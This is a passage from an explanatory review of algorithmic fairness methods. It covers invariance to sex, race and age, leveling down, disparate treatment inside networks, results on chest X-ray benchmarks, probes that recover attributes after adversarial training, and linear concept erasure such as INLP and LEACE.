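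Altering only the score, by contrast, brought probes close to chance with a loss of 0.003 to 0.015, and the smallest of these losses is within the usual variation between seeds. However, the version that uses sex can produce different scores for the same image, so someone who sees repeated scores can recover information about the patient's sex. The version that does not use sex passed this test as well. In the main experiments, too, the invariant edema model had a parity gap of only 0.9 points. For a hospital that needs one independent score, the loss does appear to be small, and the small difference in base rates is enough to explain why.

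Parikh and colleagues had first tried adversarial training on the X-rays, with eight adversary strengths and five seeds. This training kept task AUROC at about 0.84, but probes still recovered sex with an AUROC of about 0.95. Without the probes, the method would have seemed to achieve invariance to sex with little loss of accuracy.

### When base rates change after training

Parikh and colleagues had proved that class-conditional invariance still holds when base rates change, but full invariance does not. To check this, they trained models on data in which the groups had equal base rates and tested them on data with increasingly unequal ones. They created the gap by deleting positive cases from one group, so the remaining positive and negative cases looked the same as before.

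The invariant model's parity gap rose from 2 to 19 points. The class-conditional model's parity gap rose from 1 to 32 points, but its equalized-odds gap fell from 5 to 3 points. The larger parity gap results from better prediction, since under equalized odds a more informative score produces a wider gap in positive rates.

This is better evidence for the mathematics than for what would happen in practice, because the deletion guarantees that the theorem's main assumption holds. When a disease becomes more common, the new cases may be milder or look different on an X-ray. When a recession raises defaults, many of the new defaulters resemble people who used to repay. Equalized odds can also fail under such changes. *Fairness and Robustness in Anti-Causal Prediction* draws a similar link between equalized odds and robustness, but for tasks in which the outcome and the attribute cause the input,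 as a disease causes signs on an image.

Developers can have reasons to prefer full invariance to class-conditional invariance, although Parikh and colleagues conclude otherwise. Class-conditional invariance assumes that the recorded outcomes are accurate. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, equalizing the scores of people with the same arrest record preserves that difference. Someone who distrusts the labels may therefore still want full invariance, which is defined without them. Full invariance can also be applied where outcomes are unknown, as Parikh and colleagues note.

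### Leveling down

A method can close a gap by helping the worse-off group, harming the better-off one, or both. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) call it "leveling down" when a method harms a better-off group without helping anyone else. They trace it to how researchers state the problem. If fairness means a small difference between groups, and the only other goal is accuracy, nothing in the problem favors raising one group over lowering the other.

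The lender with 200 applicants reaches parity most accurately by cutting approvals in Group 1 from 80 to 40, the same number as in Group 2. Of the 40 people it newly refuses, 24 would have repaid, and nobody in Group 2 gains a loan. Approving 80 people in each group would also reach parity, but with 62 percent accuracy instead of 70, so a method that maximizes accuracy will level down here.

The harm can be more serious in medicine, because a less accurate diagnosis for one patient rarely benefits another. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, described such results in image classifiers as Pareto inefficient, meaning that some people could be better off without anyone else being worse off. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite it as evidence that fairness methods can make every group worse off.

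The near-invariant Adult model harmed women, the group that fairness methods usually aim to help. Its score lost nearly all its information about which women had high incomes, but it still distinguished high-income men from other men. On the other four tabular tasks, the calibration slope in the group with the lower base rate fell to about 0.5. The X-ray models changed far less. On edema, the slope fell from 0.98 to 0.88 for women and from 0.93 to 0.86 for men.

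Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rate constraints as an alternative. A hospital might require a test to detect at least a given share of cancers in every group, without requiring the shares to be equal. If the lender required an approval rate of at least 60 percent, it would approve 20 more people in Group 2 and still approve everyone it accepts now. But 16 of those 20 would default, accuracy would fall to 68 percent, and a 20-point gap would remain. A loan that someone cannot repay may also leave them worse off, so developers need to choose a rate that helps people when it rises.

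One reply to the objection is that equalizing can redistribute loans instead of only taking them away. If the lender has money for only 120 loans, giving 60 to each group moves 20 from Group 1 to Group 2, which Mittelstadt and colleagues do not count as leveling down. An egalitarian could also argue that equality has value in itself, or that a tool that works equally badly for everyone puts more pressure on its owner to improve it. Mittelstadt and colleagues consider philosophical and legal justifications of this kind and do not reject all of them in principle, but they object that researchers almost never collect the evidence needed to support one. An easy first step would be to report each group's error rates before and after the intervention, instead of only the gap between them.

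### Different treatment inside the network

Parity can also lead a model to treat people differently because of their sex or race, even when that information is not an input. In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) tested this on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels such as "smiling", "young" and "male". They used every ordered pair of nine labels, one as the outcome and the other as the sensitive attribute, which gave 72 tasks. For each task, they trained image classifiers with a penalty on the squared difference between the groups' average scores, using 12 penalty strengths.

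As the penalty grew, the attribute became easier, not harder, to recover from the network's last layer in 71 of the 72 tasks, and the trend was statistically significant in 62. When the network predicted whether a person was labeled attractive, a linear classifier could eventually recover the person's sex from the last layer with 98 percent accuracy, over eight points more than without the penalty.

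The penalty constrains only the scores, so the network can still use the attribute to compute them. Menon and Williamson's formula implies that the most accurate way to achieve parity is to shift the threshold for each group, which a network can do only if it can distinguish the groups.

To see whether the networks behaved this way, Lohaus and colleagues built a model that does so openly. It has two outputs computed from the same last layer, *f* for the outcome and *g* for the attribute, and combines them into one score:

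*F* = *f* + *a*₁*g* + *a*₂

If *g* is close to 1 for men and 0 for women, a negative *a*₁ lowers every man's score by the same amount. Because *f* and *g* are both weighted sums of the same features, a developer can merge them into a single output, giving the network the same architecture as an ordinary one.

With suitable values of *a*₁ and *a*₂, this model reproduced the penalized network's decisions about as well as retraining that network from a new random starting point did. The researchers then replaced each person's *g* with the typical value for the other sex. In the attractiveness task, this changed up to 30 percent of decisions at the strongest penalties, compared with roughly 7 percent when they retrained the network. For a method that edits the training labels to equalize positive rates, up to 35 percent of decisions changed. In the smiling task, where the penalty reduced the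 parity gap only from 15 to 10 points, few decisions changed, and Lohaus and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from that task.

Imitating a network's decisions does not prove that the network computes them in the same way, although the rising accuracy of the sex classifier makes this plausible. Retraining alone changes so many decisions that no one can attribute a particular person's result to their sex, so the evidence applies only to the systematic treatment of groups.

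Lohaus and colleagues do not expect the finding to apply to methods that remove the attribute from the last layer, but they did not test those methods. Removing the attribute there does not guarantee equal treatment. Parikh and colleagues note that if a disease looks different in men and women, an invariant model may have to give different representations to two patients with similar physiology. Fair normalizing flows explicitly treat men and women differently by passing their data through different encoders.

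In the United States, the difference in treatment may be illegal. A 1991 amendment to the main employment discrimination statute bans setting different cutoff scores on employment tests by race or sex, even to remedy past inequality. Lohaus and colleagues argue that courts look at how a decision-maker systematically behaves, so inferring sex from a photograph is no defense. EU law gives more room to correct indirect discrimination.

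Legal scholars disagree about how widely such arguments apply. Joshua Kroll and colleagues argued that building nondiscrimination into an algorithm's design is safer than adjusting scores afterwards. Lohaus and colleagues think this view depends on not knowing what the network does internally. Deborah Hellman holds that using a protected attribute in a decision can sometimes be lawful, because the law turns on intent. Jason Bent argues the opposite about training, because he thinks combining racial data with any fairness constraint shows an intent to treat races differently. Lohaus and colleagues take a position between Kroll's and Bent's, saying the answer depends on the particular system and its data.

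They also describe a possible defense. Discrimination claims of this kind compare people in similar situations, which here means people with similar scores from the unconstrained model. If that model learned from biased labels, two people with the same score may not be similarly qualified, and treating them differently may correct for that bias. A developer could use this defense much more easily for a score trained on biased performance reviews than for one trained on a direct and reliable measure of performance.

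## What has it cost on medical images and faces?

On chest X-rays, training a model to hide a patient's sex, race or age has usually lowered AUROC by 0.02 or less. On celebrity photographs, adversarial training lowered average precision by almost three points, while simpler methods raised it. Making X-ray scores independent of these attributes would probably reduce AUROC more than these studies found. When researchers used probes, they could usually still recover the attribute, and most studies compared groups' error rates or AUROC rather than their score distributions.

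### An attribute without a column

Deleting a column can remove sex from a table, but in an X-ray sex affects the shape of the whole chest. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Judy Gichoya and colleagues found that networks could predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, CT scans, mammograms and X-rays of the neck, although clinicians cannot. The team filtered out fine detail or broad shading to find the source of the signal, but had difficulty locating it. Networks can also predict age, smoking status and blood pressure from photographs of the retina, according to *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*.

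Networks encode sensitive attributes even when nobody trains them to. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, ran CheXpert X-rays through DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, without changing its weights. Linear probes on the resulting features predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.98, age with 0.85 and race with 0.76.

Editing an image to hide the sensitive attribute is the nearest equivalent to deleting a column from a table. *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026) describes a generative model that edits X-rays this way while keeping them readable for radiologists. The edits narrowed the difference in AUROC between men and women from 0.031 to 0.026 and left the difference between age groups unchanged. Most researchers instead try to remove the attribute from the network's features.

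### Objects and faces

In *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition*, Wang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) began with an artificial bias. They took 50,000 small training pictures of ten kinds of object and turned half of them gray. The gray pictures made up 95 percent of the pictures for five kinds of object and 5 percent for the other five. The test set contained every picture in both color and gray, so a network that associated color with certain objects would make more mistakes.

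Wang and colleagues then trained networks to recognize the labels in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. On average, 80 percent of the pictures with a given label show people of the same sex. They measured average precision, which summarizes how well a score ranks positive cases above negative ones, and weighted the pictures so that men and women counted equally among the positives.

| Method | Objects: accuracy | Faces: average precision |
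|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained model | 88.5% | 74.7% |
| Adversary that pushes its guesses toward 50–50 | 83.8% | 71.9% |
| Adversarial debiasing with the projection step | 84.1% | Not reported |
| Oversampling of rare combinations | 89.1% | 77.6% |
| Separate classifier for each group | 92.0% | 76.3% |

The method in the last row computes one set of features but has a separate output layer for each group, trained only on that group's pictures. For a new picture, the model adds the two layers' scores, so it doesn't need to know the group. On faces, using only the layer for the person's own sex gave 73.8 percent, less than the unconstrained model, so the benefit came from combining the two layers. It was largest for labels that were very unevenly distributed between men and women.

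Wang and colleagues checked how well adversarial training removed color information in the object task. A linear probe could tell color pictures from gray ones with 99.0 percent accuracy before the training and 78.2 percent afterwards. A probe on the features of a network trained only on color pictures, which had no reason to learn the difference, reached 82 percent. Features that are useful for recognizing objects evidently also reveal whether a picture is in color, and they suggest that this is why suppressing the information hurt accuracy.

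The skewed training data is a second reason. Anyone who knows which object a training picture shows can guess with 95 percent accuracy whether it is in color, so an adversary penalizes the network for recognizing the object. The outcome "belongs to one of the five mostly colored classes" has a base rate of 95 percent among color pictures and 5 percent among gray ones. By Zhao and Gordon's bound, a classifier that satisfies parity must then have error rates on color and gray pictures that sum to at least 0.9, which is close to guessing. The network still recognizes 84 percent of objects, so its scores were probably far from independent of color on the training data. An adversary that also received the true class would not have penalized the network for recognizing the object.

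In the face experiment, Wang and colleagues required adversarial training to lower a sex classifier's accuracy by at least one percentage point only, and chose the qualifying model with the best average precision. That model still lost 2.8 points of average precision, and its errors exaggerated existing imbalances more than the unconstrained model's did. For a typical label that is more common among women, the share of women among positive predictions was 1.9 points above their true share, compared with 1.0 point without the adversary. With separate classifiers, it was 3.5 points below the true share. The CelebA figures come from single training runs, while the results on objects are averages of five.

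Later work on image classifiers, including Lohaus and colleagues' CelebA experiments, was no more encouraging. *MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022) cites Zietlow and colleagues' finding that leveling down is typical of large vision networks.

### Ten alternatives to ordinary training

MEDFAIR is a benchmark of ten sets of medical images, including chest X-rays, skin photographs and brain scans. Zong and colleagues trained more than 7,000 models to compare ordinary training with ten alternatives. Three of the alternatives train an adversary on the representation: one by Madras and colleagues, one by Zhao and colleagues, and Learning Not to Learn, by Byungju Kim and colleagues.

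The table shows their results on the two largest data sets, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital. The task was to tell whether an X-ray shows any abnormality. Each cell gives the overall AUROC and, in parentheses, the difference between the highest and lowest group AUROCs.

| Data set and attribute | Unconstrained model | Madras and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues | Learning Not to Learn |
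|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, age | 0.881 (0.103) | 0.877 (0.050) | 0.869 (0.057) | 0.856 (0.243) |
| CheXpert, sex | 0.881 (0.000) | 0.878 (0.002) | 0.880 (0.001) | 0.869 (0.002) |
| CheXpert, race | 0.879 (0.002) | 0.880 (0.000) | 0.878 (0.001) | 0.867 (0.001) |
| MIMIC-CXR, age | 0.864 (0.053) | 0.861 (0.049) | 0.857 (0.047) | 0.841 (0.092) |
| MIMIC-CXR, sex | 0.865 (0.014) | 0.863 (0.016) | 0.864 (0.014) | 0.852 (0.017) |
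| MIMIC-CXR, race | 0.863 (0.009) | 0.864 (0.008) | 0.862 (0.007) | 0.850 (0.009) |

The first two adversarial methods lost very little accuracy, but the gaps for sex and race were already small. The only large improvement was for age on CheXpert, where the method of Madras and colleagues halved the gap. That result is hard to trust because the AUROC of the age group with the lowest score ranged from 0.55 to 0.85 across the 11 methods. The youngest patients account for less than 1 percent of the images, so their AUROC is difficult to measure.

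Over all 18 combinations of data set and attribute, Zong and colleagues found that no method was significantly better than ordinary training on overall AUROC, the AUROC of the worst-served group or the gap between groups. The same was true when they tested the models on images from a different source.

However, the statistical test, which compares the 11 methods' average ranks, had little power to detect an improvement. By the standard formula, two methods differ significantly over 18 combinations only if their average ranks are at least about 3.6 apart. Ordinary training had an average rank of 4.6 for overall AUROC, so another method would have had to come first almost every time to be significantly better. The tests on new sources covered only eight combinations, which raises the required difference to about 5.3. Ordinary training's average rank there was better than 6 on all three measures,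 so even a method that always came first would not have been significantly better. The benchmark therefore shows that adversarial methods bring no large and consistent benefit, but it can't rule out a modest one.

A small study could easily find a benefit by chance. On 420 retinal photographs, the method of Madras and colleagues raised AUROC by 0.13 when the attribute was age and lowered it by 0.04 when the attribute was sex. The unconstrained model uses neither attribute in training, yet its AUROC was 0.65 in the age experiment and 0.78 in the sex experiment.

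When Zong and colleagues made the simpler change of choosing among ordinary models by the worst-served group's AUROC instead of the overall AUROC, that group's results improved significantly without a significant loss overall.

MEDFAIR did not use probes, so its results don't directly show whether any method removed the attribute.

### Within one hospital and beyond it

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reached a more favorable conclusion about adversarial training in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR to predict an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung or the absence of any finding. The sensitive attributes were age, race, sex, and the combination of sex and race. Two of the six training methods were adversarial. One was a domain-adversarial network, which aims for representation invariance, and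 the other was a version of it that aims for class-conditional invariance.

Yang and colleagues measured how often a model missed disease in each group. For the "no finding" task, this means classifying a sick patient as healthy. Unconstrained models had gaps of up to 30 percentage points between age groups. For an enlarged heart, the gap between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 or over was 20 points. Either adversarial training or a method that concentrates on the group with the highest loss could close this 20-point gap. The researchers describe the resulting AUROCs as similar to the unconstrained model's.

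They also froze each model's features and trained a logistic regression to predict the group from them. The better it predicted the group, the larger the gap in missed disease between groups tended to be, with a correlation of 0.82 for age on the "no finding" task and 0.59 for sex on collapsed lungs. This doesn't prove that encoding the group causes the gap, because a training setting that weakens the encoding can also change the scores in other ways.

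Smaller gaps came with losses that AUROC doesn't measure. On the "no finding" task, models with a smaller gap in missed disease had a larger gap in calibration error (the correlation was −0.85 for age and −0.73 for sex). They also had lower average precision and lower F1 scores, which combine precision with the true positive rate.

Yang and colleagues then tested the models on five other X-ray collections, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Models that were accurate in Boston tended to be accurate elsewhere, but in five of 16 combinations of task and attribute, models with smaller fairness gaps in Boston had larger ones elsewhere. In a separate example, an ordinary model trained on CheXpert declared sick men and women healthy at nearly equal rates. On MIMIC-CXR, this error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men.

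Yang and colleagues compared eight ways to choose a model for a new hospital when the developer cannot collect data there. They considered only models whose AUROC was close to that of the best unconstrained model. Choosing the model whose features contained the least information about the group led to smaller gaps at new sites than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. Among the six training methods, the domain-adversarial network had the smallest average gap at new sites.

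That finding is useful, but less certain than its published *P* value of about 10⁻¹¹⁷ suggests. The comparison covered 42 settings, and with 42 results on each side, the test can't give a *P* value below about 10⁻²⁴. The calculation must therefore have treated the study's 1,000 random resamples of those settings as independent evidence.

### Claims of gains since 2025

Yi, Xiong and colleagues (2025) report in *AdFair-CLIP* that training against an adversary improved both fairness and accuracy. They trained a model to match X-rays with the radiologists' reports, while training an adversary to predict race or sex from the combined image and text features. The model can then diagnose without labeled examples by comparing an X-ray with a short description of each disease.

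Sun, Li and Sun (2026), in *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-ray Diagnosis*, trained a network to produce one set of features for disease and another for demographics, and penalized correlations between them. They also trained it to make features more similar for patients from different groups who have the same diagnosis and similar-looking disease. The penalty on individual features applies within each diagnosis, so it is closer to class-conditional invariance than to full invariance. They compared this method with a domain-adversarial network on the same four tasks that Yang and colleagues used, with 34,809 CheXpert images and eight groups defined by age, sex and ethnicity.

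Askari and Golnari took two networks that other teams had trained on medical images, BiomedCLIP and RAD-DINO, and applied linear concept erasure to the networks' features. This method adjusts the features so that no linear classifier can recover a chosen attribute from the data used to fit the adjustment. They erased sex, race and age together, then trained a small classifier on the adjusted features.

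The gap in the table is the equalized-odds gap for the first two studies. For Askari and Golnari, it is how much more often the model declared sick patients healthy when they were under 40 than when they were in the largest age group.

| Study and method | AUROC | Gap, in points | Probe for sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi and colleagues, adversary for race | 0.839 → 0.851 | 15.8 → 6.0 | None |
| Yi and colleagues, adversary for sex | 0.839 → 0.846 | 11.6 → 8.7 | None |
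| Sun and colleagues, domain-adversarial network | 0.838 → 0.818 | 15.4 → 15.7 | Accuracy 86.2% → 86.0% |
| Sun and colleagues, new method | 0.838 → 0.834 | 15.4 → 10.9 | Accuracy 86.2% → 82.5% |
| Askari and Golnari, erasure on BiomedCLIP | Loss of about 0.02 | 16.7 → 5.4 | AUROC 0.914 → 0.794 |
| Askari and Golnari, erasure on RAD-DINO | Loss of about 0.01 | 13.6 → 10.1 | AUROC 0.998 → 0.994 |

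None of these studies shows how much accuracy is lost by removing a sensitive attribute, because none demonstrated removal. About 59 percent of CheXpert images show men, so always guessing "male" would be right about 59 percent of the time, and Sun and colleagues' new method reduced the probe's accuracy only to 82.5 percent. The domain-adversarial network lost 0.020 of AUROC and hid almost none of the information about sex. Parikh and colleagues also found that sex was still easy to recover after adversarial training. Erasure stopped most linear probes from recovering sex, but a small neural network still recovered it almost perfectly from RAD-DINO's features.

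Erasure still reduced the age gap, especially on BiomedCLIP, where the gap shrank in all three training runs. But it reversed the gap for the oldest patients. The model wrongly classified them as healthy 2.7 points less often than the largest age group before erasure, and 3.5 points more often afterwards.

The gains Yi and colleagues report need more support because their test set has only 450 X-rays, 90 for each of five conditions, balanced by race and sex. If each condition had 30 images from each of the three racial groups, a true positive rate of 60 percent would have a standard error of about 9 points. Repeating the training three times doesn't reduce that error, because the test images stay the same. Two other fairness methods in the same comparison raised AUROC for race to 0.846 and 0.851, so the improvement isn't specific to the adversary.

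Hiding race can still improve accuracy. The training data were mostly from white patients, and some conditions were more common in certain racial groups. A model can learn those associations and then do worse on a balanced test set where they no longer hold. Hiding race would help on that test set, but not in a hospital whose patients resemble the training data.

### Why the reports conflict

MEDFAIR measured fairness differently from Yang and colleagues, which alone could explain much of their disagreement. A group's AUROC depends only on how the model ranks people within that group. Ranking the lender's 200 applicants within their own groups makes the scores independent of group, but on average it leaves the AUROCs unchanged, at 0.73 in Group 1 and 0.77 in Group 2. So the AUROC gap that MEDFAIR reports can't show whether invariance has succeeded. Zong and colleagues present the gap as in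 line with equalized odds, but equal AUROCs are a much weaker condition, which follows from equalized odds but can also hold without it.

The gap between groups in missed disease, by contrast, depends on the threshold. Yang and colleagues used a single threshold for all groups in each model. If older patients have more disease and so higher scores, the model will catch a larger share of the sick patients among them. Any method that moves the groups' scores closer together can narrow this gap, even if it doesn't recognize disease any better. That would also explain why calibration got worse. A hospital could get a similar effect by setting a separate threshold for each age group, but none of the six methods in the study does this.

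The difference in base rates determines how much there is to lose. Let *D* be the overall AUROC minus 1/2, and *D*ₐ the same quantity within group *a*. The group makes up a share *π*ₐ of the population and has base rate *p*ₐ, and the overall base rate is *p*. If the score is independent of the group and has no ties, then

*D* = (sum over groups of *π*ₐ*p*ₐ(1 − *p*ₐ)*D*ₐ) / (*p*(1 − *p*)).

A positive case in group *a* then has an average percentile of 1/2 + (1 − *p*ₐ)*D*ₐ, and averaging this over all positive cases gives the formula. For the lender, *D*ₐ is 0.233 in one group and 0.267 in the other, *p*ₐ(1 − *p*ₐ) is 0.24 in both, and *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25. Independence therefore lowers the AUROC from 0.776 to 0.74.

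On CheXpert, the share of X-rays with an abnormality differs by only 0.3 percentage points between men and women, and by 0.1 points between white and other patients. The formula then gives an overall AUROC equal to the average within the groups, so independence should reduce accuracy very little. Finding no loss for sex or race on that task is therefore consistent with the formula but is little evidence about the training method. On MIMIC-CXR, the share is 63 percent for men and 57 percent for women, which would reduce *D* by only 0.3 percent. The reduction for race would be about 2 percent.

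Age is different because the share with an abnormality on MIMIC-CXR rises from 37 percent among patients aged 20 to 40 to 77 percent among those over 80, so making scores independent of age would shrink *D* by about 6 percent. The adversarial model of Madras and colleagues had an AUROC of at most 0.860 in any age group, which means an age-independent score could not have had an overall AUROC above about 0.84. The model's overall AUROC in MEDFAIR was 0.861. Its small loss is therefore a sign, even without a probe, that its score still depended on age.

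Tuning and the choice of baseline explain some of the remaining conflict. The domain-adversarial network was among the best methods in Yang and colleagues' study but did worse than ordinary training in Sun and colleagues' study, although both teams studied the same four diagnoses. Yang and colleagues trained it with 12 settings and three seeds for every task and attribute, so they could choose the best compromise among dozens of models. Sun and colleagues report one average result for each method, without its variation between training runs. Yi and colleagues' unconstrained baseline learned from reports rather than disease labels, so it had more room for improvement than a network trained directly on the diagnosis. When they added a classifier trained on 10 percent of the labels, the baseline's AUROC rose to 0.860, and the adversary's advantage shrank from 0.012 to 0.004 for race and from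 0.007 to 0.003 for sex.

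## Can the attribute still be recovered after training?

The attribute can often be recovered after training. In experiments on tweets, an adversary's accuracy at guessing the author's race, gender or age fell to roughly chance during training, but a probe trained afterwards on the same representation still did better than chance. A small drop in the classifier's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that removing the attribute does little harm, unless researchers have checked with a probe that the attribute is gone.

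### What an adversary's failure proves

Let *H*(*A* | *Z*) be the uncertainty about a person's group that remains once we know their representation *Z*. An adversary's average logarithmic loss has two parts:

adversary's loss = *H*(*A* | *Z*) + shortfall

The adversary's loss is the remaining uncertainty about the group plus a shortfall, which measures how far the adversary's estimated probabilities are from the best possible ones. The shortfall is never negative, so the loss is an upper limit on the remaining uncertainty. A low loss proves that the representation reveals the group. The representation may still reveal the group when the loss is high, because the shortfall may account for the high loss.

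For the lender with 200 applicants, the best adversary has a loss of 0.88 bits. An adversary that ignores the score and gives everyone a 50 percent chance of belonging to Group 1 has a loss of 1 bit, which is what the best adversary would have if the score were independent of group. *Deep Concept Removal* (Klochkov, Ton and colleagues, 2023) describes the adversary's loss as a proxy for how much the representation reveals. That is reasonable only if the trained adversary's loss is close to the best adversary's.

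Like an adversary's failure, a probe's failure to recover the attribute doesn't prove that the attribute is gone. But a probe usually misses less, because the representation stays fixed while the probe learns, whereas in adversarial training the network keeps changing the representation to defeat the current adversary. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) repeatedly retrains its probe from scratch for a similar reason, since a new probe can find what is left after the method removes the easiest signal. Even a very strong probe cannot certify removal. *LEACE* (2023) points out that a representation could in principle contain the attribute in encrypted form, which no practical probe would detect.

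### Race, gender and age in tweets

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained networks on about 160,000 tweets at a time to predict either whether a tweet was positive or negative, judged by its emojis, or whether it mentioned another user. They first deleted the emojis and mentions from the text. The race labels came from an algorithm that used the user's location and words, so they largely reflect dialect. The age and gender labels came from the profiles of 436 users. The tweets were split evenly between groups and between outcomes, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

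The adversary and the probe had the same architecture and learned from the same tweets. The arrows show the change from ordinary to adversarial training.

| Task and attribute | Task accuracy | Adversary's distance from 50% | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 67.4% → 64.7% | 1.0 point | 64.5% → 56.0% |
| Mention, race | 81.2% → 81.5% | 3.9 points | 71.5% → 63.1% |
| Mention, gender | 77.5% → 75.6% | 0.5 points | 60.1% → 58.5% |
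| Mention, age | 74.7% → 72.5% | 0.4 points | 59.4% → 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed some of the information about race. For gender and age, it lowered the probe's accuracy by only about two points, and task accuracy also fell by about two points. Because the attempt was unsuccessful, this drop in task accuracy does not show how much accuracy would be lost if the information were removed.

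If the guesses of a probe with 63.1 percent accuracy were used as decisions, one group would receive positive decisions 26 percentage points more often than the other. A later classifier using the same representation could therefore have a demographic parity gap at least that large.

Overfitting does not explain the leak. If the network had learned to hide the attribute only in the tweets it trained on, a probe should have failed on those tweets. But probes were right 58 to 64 percent of the time on training tweets that Elazar and Goldberg had held back from the probe. On 166,000 new tweets, the probe's accuracy for race in the sentiment task rose from 56.0 to 59.7 percent.

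### Stronger adversaries

Elazar and Goldberg then tried adversaries with up to 8,000 hidden units instead of 300, heavier weights on the adversary's loss, and several adversaries at once. No setting worked best in every case, and the attribute could still be recovered after training with all of them.

Five simultaneous adversaries reduced the probe's accuracy to 54.8 percent for race in the sentiment task and 54.1 percent for gender. A weight of 5 reduced it to 53.2 percent for age. In these runs, task accuracy was 3.6, 3.2 and 5.7 points below the unconstrained model's, compared with losses of 2.7, 1.9 and 2.2 points for the standard adversary. The measured accuracy loss was therefore larger when the probe recovered less of the attribute. These are the lowest probe accuracies among 14 settings, so some of the improvement may be due to chance. Stronger settings failed on the sentiment task,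 where the model did no better than guessing with a weight of 5 and did not train at all with ten adversaries.

Elazar and Goldberg also made the data unbalanced so that, in their example, one group wrote 80 percent of the positive tweets and 20 percent of the negative ones. The unconstrained sentiment model's accuracy rose to 79.5 percent, because race now helped predict sentiment. With the standard adversary, accuracy was 76.8 percent, and a probe tested on balanced tweets recovered race 60.6 percent of the time.

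The model's accuracy alone shows that its decisions still depend on race. With an 80–20 split, the two groups' base rates are 80 and 20 percent, so by Zhao and Gordon's bound their error rates must sum to at least 0.6 under demographic parity. No classifier with parity could be more than 70 percent accurate on such tweets, but this model lost less than three points of accuracy and stayed at 76.8 percent.

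### 110,000 automated attacks

Researchers who do use probes often try only a few and don't always report the settings. In *10 Years of Fair Representations*, Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024) instead used automated machine learning, which searches over many kinds of model and their settings. They ran about 225,000 model fits and 110,000 automated attacks, covering eight methods on six data sets: Adult, German Credit, COMPAS, bank marketing, and census data from Alaska and Hawaii.

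For each method, Cerrato and colleagues increased the weight on fairness from 0 to 1 in eleven steps. At each step, they tried to recover the sensitive attribute of held-out people from the representation in the second-to-last layer.

| Attack fell to about chance at high fairness weights | Attack stayed well above chance at many or all weights |
|---|---|
| BinaryMI, which switches its features on or off at random | Adversarial training with gradient reversal |
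| DetBinaryMI, the same model without the randomness | A pair of normalizing flows |
| The variational fair autoencoder of Louizos and colleagues | The prototype method of Zemel and colleagues |
| Another variational autoencoder, ICVAE | Deep Domain Confusion, which uses an MMD penalty |

The methods on the left either add randomness or quantize their features, meaning that they round them to a few values. Those on the right do neither, at least in the software that Cerrato and colleagues used. They explain the pattern with a theorem: if every layer of a network is one-to-one, so that two different people never get the same representation, then

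*I*(*Z*; *A*) = *I*(*X*; *A*)

where *I* is mutual information and *X* is the original input. Someone who could run the network backwards would recover the input and everything it reveals about the attribute. Training can squeeze the groups so close together that a weak adversary fails, but the information is still there. Rounding can destroy it by giving different people the same features, and randomness can destroy it by making the features overlap.

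The theorem justifies distrust of deterministic, unquantized networks, but it doesn't show that they can never remove an attribute. Cerrato and colleagues assume a one-to-one activation function and treat the whole layer as one-to-one, but whether a layer is one-to-one also depends on its weights. A deterministic layer that multiplies the column for sex by zero gives the same output for people who differ only in sex. The theorem also doesn't cover the common ReLU activation, which turns every negative number into zero. In the experiments, however, an adversarial model with ReLU did not consistently remove the attribute either.

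DetBinaryMI is the most useful comparison because it suggests that rounding can prevent recovery of the attribute without added randomness. The other methods differ in too many ways to isolate the cause. Cerrato and colleagues also chose each model's settings for predictive performance with the fairness weight at zero, which may have hurt adversarial training because it is unstable. BinaryMI is their own method, which could bias the comparison, but the pair of flows that leaked the attribute is also theirs.

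### Erasing a linear signal

Concept erasure edits the representation after training instead of using an adversary during it. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed iterative null-space projection. The developer trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute and then removes the direction it uses. If *w* holds the classifier's weights, the projection is

*P* = *I* − *ww*ᵀ / ‖*w*‖²

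where *I* is now the identity matrix. The developer trains another classifier on the projected data, removes its direction too, and repeats until linear classifiers do no better than guessing.

Suppose a representation has two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and two equally large groups have normal distributions with the same spread and averages of (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Across both groups combined, each feature has a variance of 2 and their covariance is 1. The best linear classifier uses the sign of 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ and predicts group membership correctly 92 percent of the time. Projection moves each person to the nearest point on the line *x*₂ = 2*x*₁, where the classifier's output is always zero. But the group averages are then (0.2, 0.4) and (−0.2, −0.4), so a new classifier is still right 61 percent of the time. A further round would remove the only remaining direction and so erase the whole representation.

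*LEACE*, short for least-squares concept erasure, needs only one step. The formula is

*r*(*x*) = *x* − *W*⁺*PW*(*x* − *μ*)

Here *μ* is the overall average, *W* rescales the data so that all directions have equal variance and no correlation, *W*⁺ reverses that rescaling, and *P* now projects onto the rescaled covariance between the features and the attribute. For two groups whose averages differ by *d*, with an invertible covariance matrix Σ, it becomes

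*r*(*x*) = *x* − *d* × [*d*ᵀΣ⁻¹(*x* − *μ*)] / [*d*ᵀΣ⁻¹*d*]

In the example, this turns (*x*₁, *x*₂) into (*x*₁/2, *x*₂). Everyone ends up on the same line as before, but they move parallel to the difference between the group averages, so both averages become (0, 0). Setting *x*₁ to zero would also equalize the averages, but the average squared change would be 2 instead of 1.5. *LEACE* proves that no other edit of this linear kind can equalize the averages with a smaller average squared change.

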